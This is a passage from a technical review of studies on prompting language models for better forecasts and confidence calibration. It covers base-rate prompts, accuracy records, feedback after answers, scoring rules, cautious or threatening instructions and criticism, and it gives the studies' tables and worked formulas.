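The table shows the control and ten of the other prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

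| Prompt | What it adds | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Count how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | Compare with several kinds of similar event | −0.004 | 13.9 |
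| Anti-Biasing (Overconfidence) | Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Scoring Rule | A rule for scoring the forecast | +0.006 | 14.8 |
| Few-Shot | Three example forecasts | +0.007 | 15.4 |
| Fermi Estimate | Build a rough estimate from smaller parts | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Generate several answers and choose the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

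Only the last two differed reliably from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. The improvement from Base Rate First would be unusual if it were the only prompt in the study, with a probability of about 4% of arising by chance. But with 37 prompts, luck alone should produce one or two results like that, and after correction for the number of comparisons the probability is about 25%. (The paper prints 0.77, apparently because it applied the correction twice. The conclusion is the same.)

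A simpler analysis in the paper does find reliable benefits of 0.016 from Base Rate First and 0.019 from Frequency-Based Reasoning. That analysis treats every forecast as independent, which is hard to accept when four models answer the same 100 questions. Asking for base rates may help a little, but the evidence is weak. Even the larger benefit is small compared with the models' average Brier scores, which ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, where answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

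The failure of the Bayesian prompt is odd, because its instructions resemble those of Base Rate First. A prior is a probability held before looking at the specific evidence, and a base rate is a common choice of prior. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. For example, the models might have counted the same evidence several times. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 20%, and a news report is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. The report raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. If the model also treats two more reports of the same story as independent evidence, it triples the odds twice more and reaches 87%. The researchers did not check the models' reasoning for this error, so this explanation is a guess.

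The prompt with example forecasts gave three probabilities, 65%, 40% and 55%, which are ten points from 50% on average. If the models had been copying these numbers, their forecasts would have moved closer to 50%. Instead, the average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 points to 15.4. It was greater than the control's under 34 of the 37 prompts, so almost any added instruction seems to have made these models' forecasts slightly more extreme.

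In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried longer prompts. They combined the more promising instructions from the first study, used the automatic prompt writers offered by OpenAI and Anthropic, and borrowed prompts from other forecasting research. They kept the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 prompts reliably improved the forecasts. Combining Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning changed the Brier score by 0.000, and combining it with Frequency-Based Reasoning changed it by −0.004.

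One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, made the forecasts reliably worse, by 0.023. It asks the model for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements that would change those odds if true, then for new odds assuming each statement is true, and finally for an overall figure. Like the Bayesian prompt, it makes the model update explicitly. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between about 41% and 45%. Perhaps imagining a series of conditions as true led the models to give the events higher odds.

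In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched through 15 candidate prompts for an earlier forecasting system. The best one asked the model for arguments on both sides, then told it to consider historical base rates and check whether it was over- or underconfident. With the selected prompts but no news articles or extra training, the system scored 0.206, against 0.208 for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Adding news articles improved the score to 0.186, so in this comparison new information helped about ten times as much as new instructions. The models in both papers are from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones might make better use of a request for base rates.

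### Extreme forecasts and overconfident ones

A forecast that an event has a 30% chance of happening is the same as 70% confidence that it won't. Average confidence, measured as the probability given to the more likely outcome, was 63.4% with the control prompt and 69.9% with the Bayesian prompt.

That rise doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because someone who knows more should give forecasts further from 50%. Moving from 63% to 70% is an improvement if the outcome has an 80% chance, but a mistake if it has a 55% chance. In the table, Chain of Thought and Fermi Estimate produced the same average distance from 50%, 17.2 points, but the estimated Brier score improved under one and worsened under the other.

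The Brier score can separate useful distance from useless distance. Let $d_i$ be a forecast minus 0.5, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and −1 if it is on the wrong side. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=0.25+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i|d_i|$$

The first term is the score for answering 50% every time. Moving away from 50% always increases the second term, which makes the score worse. The third term improves the score when the move is in the right direction.

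By a rough calculation from the paper's means and standard deviations, the Bayesian prompt increased the second term by 0.027. The score worsened by 0.025 as a simple average and by 0.030 in the main analysis. So the third term barely changed, and the added distance brought almost no benefit, just as if random noise had been added to the forecasts. Chain of Thought increased the second term by about 0.017, yet the score improved, so much of its added distance must have been in the right direction.

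The warning against overconfidence had almost no effect on distance or accuracy. Average distance rose by 0.3 points and the overall spread of the forecasts fell slightly, but these changes are too small to call a reversal.

Most of the calibration error in the forecasting system that Halawi and colleagues built came from underconfidence. Events it rated very unlikely happened even less often than it predicted, and events it rated very likely happened more often. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the model to hedge. More extreme forecasts would have improved the system, so a base rate or a warning that pulled its forecasts towards the middle would have made them worse.

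### How a true average can increase overconfidence

The second kind of base rate is the model's own accuracy. Telling a model how often it is right can cause problems even if the figure is true, because an average doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

Suppose a model answers 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. It gets 97% of the easy ones and 57% of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 85%. It states 99% confidence on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones, so it is about five points overconfident overall. Someone then adds a true sentence to the prompt: "You get 85% of questions like these right." The second row of the table shows what happens if the model repeats that figure for every question. The last two rows show better responses.

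| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Overall gap (points) | Gap on hard questions | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 70%, before the sentence | +5 | +13 | 0.099 | 0.83 |
| 85% / 85%, repeating the average | 0 | +28 | 0.128 | 0.50 |
| 94% / 65%, taking five points off each | 0 | +8 | 0.096 | 0.83 |
| 97% / 57%, matching each kind of question | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.83 |

Repeating the average flattens the model's confidence, so the overall gap and ECE both fall to zero. But the sentence, which was meant to lower confidence, raises it on the hard questions. Overconfidence there more than doubles, from 13 points to 28, and those are the answers a person would most want to check.

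The model doesn't have to copy the figure exactly for this to happen. Let $q$ be the true chance that an answer is right, $p$ the original stated confidence and $A$ the average in the prompt. If the model moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards the average, its new confidence is

$$p'=p+w(A-p)$$

When $q<p<A$, the answer is already overconfident, and moving it toward $A$ makes it more so. In the example, moving halfway to $A$ would raise confidence on the hard questions from 70% to 77.5% and widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 points to 20.5.

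To use the average sensibly, a model would compare it with its own average confidence, which was about five points too high, and lower all its confidence estimates by that amount. But the sentence doesn't give the model's average confidence. A better sentence would give both figures, and the best would give them separately for each kind of question.

No published experiment seems to have given a model just an accuracy figure in its prompt, whether true or false, and measured how the model's stated confidence changed. The closest experiments show the model a longer record of its answers, or tell it after each answer whether it was right.

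### Practice with a score

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a model play a confidence game before the real test, then puts the results in its prompt. The game has 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions. The model chooses one of four answers, states a confidence between 25% and 99%, and then sees the right answer and a score.

The score depends on the stated confidence $c$:

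$$s_{\text{right}}=30\log_2(4c)\qquad s_{\text{wrong}}=30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

A stated confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only five points more than at 90%, but a wrong one loses 187.

This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so honesty gives the best expected result. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is highest where

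$$\frac{q}{c}=\frac{1-q}{1-c}$$

which holds only when $c=q$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns about 19 points on average. Stating 90% earns about 13, and stating 99% loses about 14.

After the game, the researchers put the whole record at the top of each test prompt. For every round, it lists the model's answer and confidence, the right answer, the score, and the running averages for accuracy and confidence. It also includes a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65% accuracy and 83% confidence. The researchers then tell the model to adjust its confidence based on the record and to think step by step.

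Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini on academic questions, trivia and school arithmetic. Because the full method adds both the record and step-by-step reasoning, they also tested each alone. They compared the method with three others: asking the model whether its answer was correct, having it list relevant facts and reflect before answering, and taking a vote among five samples. These are the averages across models and question sets:

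| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Record and reasoning | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.668 |
| Facts and reflection | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.683 |
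| Vote among five samples | 60.5% | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.678 |

The full method reduced ECE by 58%, but reasoning alone accounts for most of that. The direct prompt made the models answer immediately, which greatly lowered the accuracy of those that do not reason by default. Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic was 30% with the direct prompt and 95% with reasoning. A model that states high confidence becomes much less overconfident when more of its answers are right, even if its stated confidence doesn't change.

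Adding the record to reasoning still lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 and the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.166, with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. The record seems to have brought overall confidence closer to accuracy without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is to be expected, since the record describes a model's habits and contains nothing about the question at hand.

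The benefit was largest for Llama and Gemma, which started out very overconfident. The record could worsen calibration for a model that was already well calibrated. On arithmetic with the direct prompt, adding the record raised gpt-oss-20B's ECE from 0.011 to 0.049, although its Brier score improved very slightly. A model's accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconceptions is not a good guide to its accuracy on school arithmetic.

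Some results also suggest overshoot. When the game lasted only ten rounds, Gemma's ECE on arithmetic averaged 0.055, compared with 0.035 for reasoning without any record. Gemma got about 95% of the problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.052 of its ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The standard deviation across runs was 0.049, so the underconfidence must have been much larger in some of them. With 50 rounds, Gemma's ECE fell to 0.014. But going from 50 to 100 rounds raised Llama's ECE on academic questions from 0.329 to 0.382.

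### Does the scoring rule matter?

The game is built around a proper scoring rule, but the scores may have little to do with its success. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which the model gains $c-0.25$ for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper too, which is a mistake. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

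$$(2q-1)(c-0.25)$$

This keeps rising with $c$ for any answer with a better than even chance of being right. The rule therefore rewards exaggeration, since the best strategy is to state 99% for those answers and 25% for any answer with a worse than even chance.

If the models had been adjusting their confidence to earn more points, changing the rule should have made a large difference. The average ECE was only 0.011 higher with the simpler rule, which is within the variation between runs. It seems more likely that the models responded to the plain parts of the record, such as the two running averages or the sentence about being overconfident. The paper did not test those parts without the scores. That would have been a useful comparison, close to testing the effect of a stated accuracy figure.

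A scoring rule in a prompt may also fail as an incentive for a more basic reason. A proper rule encourages honesty in a forecaster who tries to maximize the score. A prompt can describe points, but it doesn't change the model's training, and the model receives nothing for earning them. The "Scoring Rule" prompt in the forecasting study didn't improve accuracy either. Scoring rules have a more direct effect in training, where the score can change the model. Even there they need to be adapted, as *ConfTuner* (2025) explains, because the theory assumes a forecaster that reports a number, and a language model produces text such as "Confidence: 80%". ConfTuner therefore scores the probabilities that the model gives to the possible confidence tokens.

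### Feedback after each answer

A model can also build up a record as it works through a series of tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the instructions said that past failures on accepted contracts were a sign of overconfidence.

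The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve exactly half of them on average. They took 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and arranged them in all 512 possible sequences of success and failure. A model that accepted every task would make no profit on average.

All the models were overconfident at the first contract and remained so at the ninth, with average stated confidence above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its stated confidence somewhat and its acceptance rate much more, to about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much better decisions with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models.

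This improvement came mostly from accepting fewer contracts. AUROC rose only slightly in most models and fell in several of the smaller ones, so the better models became more careful in general after failing, but only a little better at spotting the tasks they would fail. The feedback also changed their decisions more than their stated confidence, so measuring only stated confidence would understate its effect.

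A model that learns from its record still shouldn't lower its estimate all the way to 50%, because it sees at most eight results before the last contract, and only for the contracts it accepted. Suppose it starts out believing its success rate is 80%, and gives that belief the same weight as ten earlier results, eight successes and two failures. After four more successes and four more failures, a reasonable estimate is 12 out of 18, or 67%. Some remaining overconfidence is therefore reasonable with so small a sample, but GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved, which is harder to defend. To get an estimate in advance, the researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning, which newer models normally use, so the results may understate what those models can learn.

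Feedback can also lower confidence without making it more informative. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models pairs of words. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model had to produce the second. Later, the model had to say who had supplied each second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the conversations, the model was told after each answer whether it was right.

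The models were two sizes of Gemma 3, each in two versions, along with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. Feedback lowered the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 14%, and by more for words the model had produced itself. Overall accuracy was about 57% both with and without feedback. Without feedback, the models were on average only 0.06 points more confident on a six-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong. With feedback, they were more confident when they were wrong, by the same amount.

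In the shorter conversations, feedback made Llama 3.3 70B better at identifying where the words had come from, but its AUROC for confidence was 0.34, well below chance. A user who saw all the ratings together would have been misled, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Much of this came from a difference between the two kinds of word. Among the words the user had supplied, the model's confidence became a better guide to whether it was right.

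The task is unusual, and remembering the source of a word is quite different from judging whether a factual answer is true. Still, the researchers offer an explanation that could apply more widely. A label of "right" or "wrong" doesn't explain why an answer was wrong, so a model can learn that it makes mistakes without learning which answers are likely to contain them. (Human weather forecasters, who check their predictions against the weather every day, are famously well calibrated, but they get far more feedback on a much more consistent task.)

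An older and smaller test also found no dependable effect. *GPT-4's assessment of its performance in a USMLE-based case study* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered 88 correctly with feedback and 92 without. Its confidence rose on some questions after feedback and fell on others.

### Matching the record to the question

A single average can hide the difference between easy and hard questions, so one remedy is to show the model its results on questions like the current one. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried this on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects. For each new question, they searched a database for the five most similar past questions. The prompt included those questions, the answers a model had given, and whether each answer was right. The model reading the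 prompt then stated a probability that the new answer was correct.

Here the model judging the answers was not the one that had written them. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B judged answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B:

| Judge | Answers from | ECE, without → with record | AUROC, without → with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 → 0.103 | 0.833 → 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.166 → 0.119 | 0.725 → 0.796 |
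| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 → 0.166 | 0.805 → 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.160 → 0.155 | 0.738 → 0.726 |

Both measures improved for the larger judge, Qwen3-32B. In REHEARSE, by contrast, adding the record to reasoning improved calibration but slightly lowered AUROC. Five similar cases contain some information about the current question, but only the larger model could use it. Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell slightly in both comparisons, so a record that helps one model can hurt another in the same family.

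Xiao and colleagues argue that using a different model as the judge matters very little in this test of self-assessment, because models seem to have hardly any special knowledge of their own accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each would answer a question correctly, without showing them the answer. Each predicted the other's results about as well as the other predicted its own. When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's accuracy better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. If models generally lack special knowledge of their own accuracy, a record gives a model information about itself that it can't get by introspection, which makes the quality of the record more important.

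The record can also go to whoever writes the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt after seeing its errors and calibration results. Adding the calibration results to an existing system, GEPA, improved both the answers and the Brier score on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. But when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, the same information did not help on a set of mathematics problems and slightly worsened performance on the Formula task. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted the weaker model. Their own system, which also used calibration to choose the final prompt, gave more consistent improvements.

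## Does telling a model to be cautious reduce overconfidence?

The simplest prompt fix is to tell the model to be less confident, which requires no examples or record of past answers. The user can give the model a cautious role, warn it about confident mistakes, threaten a penalty for them, or say that its answer looks wrong.

The effect depends heavily on the wording. In experiments on GPT-3.5, general requests for caution hardly changed stated confidence, while an order to give low confidence to almost every answer cut it by 15 to 26 points. Threats and criticism had less predictable effects, and in several models they raised confidence. Even an instruction that works as intended tends to lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

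### A cautious role and an order for low numbers

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, answer and state its confidence. They began one prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and another with "You are a cautious GPT". The cautious role had slightly worse calibration (an ECE of 0.281, compared with 0.274 for the confident role) and slightly better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.568). Both differences are small, and the researchers concluded that the role hardly mattered. Schoenegger and colleagues warned forecasting models against overconfidence, and the warning had just as little effect.

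*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, also with GPT-3.5. It compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence score with four longer prompts, which all told the model that it was making important decisions but then gave different advice. The table shows how each longer prompt changed mean stated confidence on seven sets of questions when the model answered without reasoning step by step.

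| Prompt | Advice | Average change (points) | Range across question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers, and give low confidence to almost all answers | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers, and give high confidence to almost all answers | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

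The cautious prompt barely lowered confidence, which agrees with the earlier result. The confident prompt lowered it slightly more. The reminder about important decisions, which was in both prompts, may have caused both drops, but the researchers did not test it separately.

Only the very cautious prompt had a large effect. It differs from the cautious prompt by one instruction, which asks for great caution and low scores for "almost all of the answers". A model can follow that instruction without any information about its own accuracy, because the instruction specifies which scores to give. To follow advice to avoid high confidence in wrong answers, a model must already be able to identify those answers, and a model that could do so reliably and reported its confidence accordingly would not need the advice.

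The two studies therefore don't really conflict. "You are a cautious GPT" describes a character and leaves the model to work out what that character would write. The very cautious prompt specifies the output. (The very confident prompt specifies it too, but GPT-3.5 already stated such high confidence that there was little room to go higher.)

### Do the lower numbers fit better?

Lowering a model's confidence helps only if it brings that confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the very cautious prompt with Object Counting, a test where the model counts items in a list. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 stated 100% confidence in answers that were right about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, the answers it still marked 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those it marked 10% were right about 10% of the time. They report a 16% reduction in ECE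 and a 29% increase in AUROC.

The rise in AUROC is surprising, because lowering every score equally would leave it unchanged. The word "almost" may explain it. A model told to give low confidence to almost all its answers has to make some exceptions, and these can reveal differences between answers that didn't show when every score was 100%. The exemplars that Zhang and colleagues found most useful may have worked similarly, by letting the model vary its scores.

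But Object Counting was a favorable case because the model was so overconfident with the plain prompt. The paper's main calibration results are for a method that combines all five prompts, so they don't show how the very cautious prompt performed alone on the other sets. We can still roughly estimate how much overconfidence could remain there. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so if accuracy stayed the same, the remaining overconfidence is at most the original ECE minus the cut in average confidence.

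| Question set | ECE with plain prompt | Cut from very cautious prompt (points) | Most overconfidence that could remain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.626 | 26.0 | 37 |
| Date Understanding | 0.602 | 25.3 | 35 |
| Object Counting | 0.456 | 16.9 | 29 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 0.296 | 16.9 | 13 |
| Business ethics | 0.260 | 20.5 | 6 |

The cut was somewhat larger on the two sets with the largest errors, but it didn't vary nearly enough to match the differences in error. ECE differed by 37 points between the first row and the last, while the cut differed by less than six. An instruction strong enough to correct the arithmetic scores would have made GPT-3.5 severely underconfident about business ethics.

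GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, and it answered these questions without working through them. Models from 2026 follow instructions more closely, so the same instruction might lower their confidence more. That would worsen the calibration of a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which was already underconfident on ConfidenceBench without being told to be cautious.

### Combining five prompts

The full SteerConf method doesn't rely on the very cautious prompt being right. It asks each question five times, once with each prompt, and uses the spread of the replies. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the five confidence scores, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $a$ the share of the five answers that match the most common one. The final confidence is

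$$c=\mu\times a\times\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the five scores are 60%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 100%. Their mean is 85% and their standard deviation is 13.4 points, so the last factor is 0.86. If all five answers agree, the final confidence is 73%. If only three agree, it is 44%. When a model's answer and score stay nearly the same whether it is told to be cautious or confident, its final confidence is only slightly below its mean score.

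Neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so the final confidence is never above the mean of the five scores. This reduction suits a very overconfident model. Without step-by-step reasoning, average ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.207 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.162 for GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.298 to 0.127 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.107 to 0.072 for GPT-4.

Calibration sometimes got worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the ECE of Llama 3 70B rose from 0.266 to 0.293 on StrategyQA and from 0.150 to 0.265 on business ethics. With reasoning, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.093 on business ethics and from 0.066 to 0.084 on Date Understanding. A likely cause is that the models overshot and became underconfident, especially GPT-4, which had little error to correct. But this is a guess, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

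Other individual results are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Llama 3 with step-by-step reasoning, one table gives an ECE of 0.209 on law questions after the full method, and another gives 0.033. On sports questions, one table shows ECE improving from 0.077 to 0.054, and another shows it worsening to 0.110. The averages, 0.079 and 0.073, are close enough that the overall conclusion still holds.

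The method also made some answers worse. It returns one of the five answers based on where the final confidence falls among the five scores, so it can pass over the answer that most of the prompts produced. GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 64.9% to 61.4% on average, and from 78.3% to 69.0% on arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues returned the most common answer instead, average accuracy rose to 66.8% and ECE was almost the same, at 0.129 compared with 0.126 for the original method. That version is the better choice for most uses.

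How much of the benefit comes from the instructions about confidence? Asking the same question five times also provides information, even if the prompt never changes. The researchers compared the full method with plain repetition on five question sets, with these results:

| Model | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | One answer | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | Same prompt five times | 0.187 | 0.730 |
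| GPT-3.5 | Full SteerConf method | 0.117 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3 70B | One answer | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 70B | Same prompt five times | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full SteerConf method | 0.075 | 0.745 |

For GPT-3.5, repetition alone gave most of the improvement in AUROC. Varying the instructions added more for Llama 3 than for GPT-3.5, and it improved ECE for both models. But these gains come from asking five times and combining the replies, which takes about five times as much compute, so they are little evidence of what adding one cautious sentence to a prompt would do.

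A later test by Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, was less favorable. They ran SteerConf on three models with seven billion parameters to compare it with their own method, which adjusts answer probabilities using a model's internal activity. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, SteerConf's accuracy was 41% to 51%, compared with 56% to 61% for ordinary few-shot prompting. But on MMLU exam questions, Mistral 7B had a lower ECE with SteerConf (0.155) than with few-shot prompting (0.185). The few-shot confidence appears to come from the probabilities of the answer options, so the ECE comparison isn't between two kinds of stated confidence.

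The paper's SteerConf results on four further tests are hard to use. On both HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation, and a mathematics test, SteerConf's accuracy is 67.4% of the few-shot accuracy and its ECE is 2.18 times the few-shot ECE for all three models. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce the same ratios each time, so these figures shouldn't count as independent evidence about SteerConf.

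### Threats

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) used a threat to encourage caution. Its "Punish" prompt told models that they would be punished for saying "certain" when the answer was wrong. The paper tested the prompt on vision-language models, which take both images and text, and on the text-only language models they are built on. The models labeled each answer certain or uncertain instead of giving a numerical confidence.

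One of the tests, Dyn-VQA, has a text version and an image version of each question. In one example, the text version asks how many humans have landed on Mars, while the image version shows Mars and asks about "this planet". The table gives shares of all answers, first without the threat and then with it.

| Model | Question version | Wrong but "certain" | Right but "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
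| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Image | 13.5% → 20.8% | 10.2% → 8.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Image | 44.4% → 48.3% | 2.2% → 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 16B | Image | 20.7% → 14.1% | 14.1% → 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Text | 9.9% → 1.8% | 17.2% → 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Text | 63.8% → 52.5% | 2.4% → 2.0% |
| Vicuna-1.5 | Text | 84.8% → 79.5% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

The threat had the opposite of its intended effect on Qwen2.5-VL. The share of confident mistakes rose by about half on Dyn-VQA, and from 32.6% to 36.6% and 37.6% to 38.7% on the other two image tests. Text-only Qwen2.5 became less confident, as intended, but it was the only text model that was already underconfident. After the threat, it called 95.6% of its answers uncertain, although 29.4% of them were right. It made far fewer confident mistakes, but its confidence labels matched the correctness of its answers slightly less often overall, 71.3% of the time compared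 with 72.9% without the threat.

DeepSeek-MoE and Vicuna show a third outcome. Both were extremely overconfident, and the threat helped a little. But more than half of DeepSeek-MoE's answers and nearly four fifths of Vicuna's were still confident mistakes.

Ding and colleagues attribute the reversal to weak instruction-following. They suggest that learning to handle images uses up capacity that a small model would otherwise have for language. They found that the threat did reduce overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while versions below 32 billion parameters responded much less. Weak instruction-following could explain why a threat has little effect on a small model, but it is a weaker explanation for why the model's confidence would rise. A model that follows instructions poorly might simply repeat the word "certain" from the prompt, as some small models repeat scores from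 exemplars, but the study did not test this.

### Telling the model it is wrong

Ding and colleagues also tried challenging the model after it answered, replying "I don't think your answer is right" before asking whether it was certain. On Dyn-VQA, this raised the share of DeepSeek-VL2's labels that matched its results from 19.9% to 80.1%.

This large improvement may not reflect better judgment, because the two figures add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if the model had called every answer certain before the challenge and every answer uncertain after it. About 80% of its answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would be correct 80% of the time, even if the model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. LLaVA did reject all its answers when challenged, so the researchers left it out of their comparison.

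The effect on Qwen2.5-VL also depended on the questions. The challenge raised its share of matching labels from 33% to 81% on Dyn-VQA, where most answers were wrong, but lowered it from 56% to 49% on MMMU Pro, a set of harder exam-style questions about images, though the model answered these correctly much more often. A prompt that challenges every answer gives the model no information about which ones are wrong, unlike a user who challenges only the answers that look wrong.

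Challenging a model can be more useful if the researcher ignores its stated confidence and checks whether its answer changes. Xiong and colleagues asked the same question several times with misleading hints, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random option. A model gets a higher confidence score if it keeps its answer despite the hints. Tentative hints worked better than forceful ones, perhaps because a forceful hint can make a model change even a well-supported answer.

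In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, hints of this kind raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.564 to 0.696, but repeating the question without hints raised it slightly more, to 0.730. For Llama 3 the hints did better, at 0.703 compared with 0.652. Llama 3's ECE rose slightly, from 0.122 to 0.135, so the hints made its confidence better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones but did not bring that confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

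### Criticism, praise and a talking toaster

Criticism can also come before the question, as in "Your last answer was full of mistakes". A sensible person might then be less sure of their next answer. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same was true of three small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B) on eight classification tasks. They compared criticism with praise, such as "You are a genius", and with irrelevant text, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy". They also tried telling the models to report the probabilities they had computed internally.

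| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Criticism raised confidence when it should have lowered it. But an irrelevant sentence about a toaster raised it by about the same amount, so the models were probably not responding to what the criticism said. Any extra text before the question may have had this effect. Praise raised confidence a little more than the toaster sentence did, but the paper doesn't test that difference.

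All three kinds of remark also weakened the connection between stated confidence and token probability. This suggests that the higher scores had no basis in what the models had computed. It doesn't show that calibration got worse, because this part of the study didn't compare confidence with correctness. Even directly instructing the models to report their internal probabilities had no reliable effect on either measure.

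The changes in confidence were small, at most 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and matter mainly as a warning about testing. If a researcher adds a cautious sentence and confidence changes by two or three points, the change may come from adding any sentence, cautious or not. Only a comparison with irrelevant text of similar length would show whether the cautious wording had an effect.

### Experts, laypeople and other roles

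Roles that imply a level of knowledge, such as "expert", have had more effect than those that only describe a manner, such as "cautious". Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B groups of ten science questions and asked each model to estimate how many it would answer correctly. In a separate prompt, the models answered the questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

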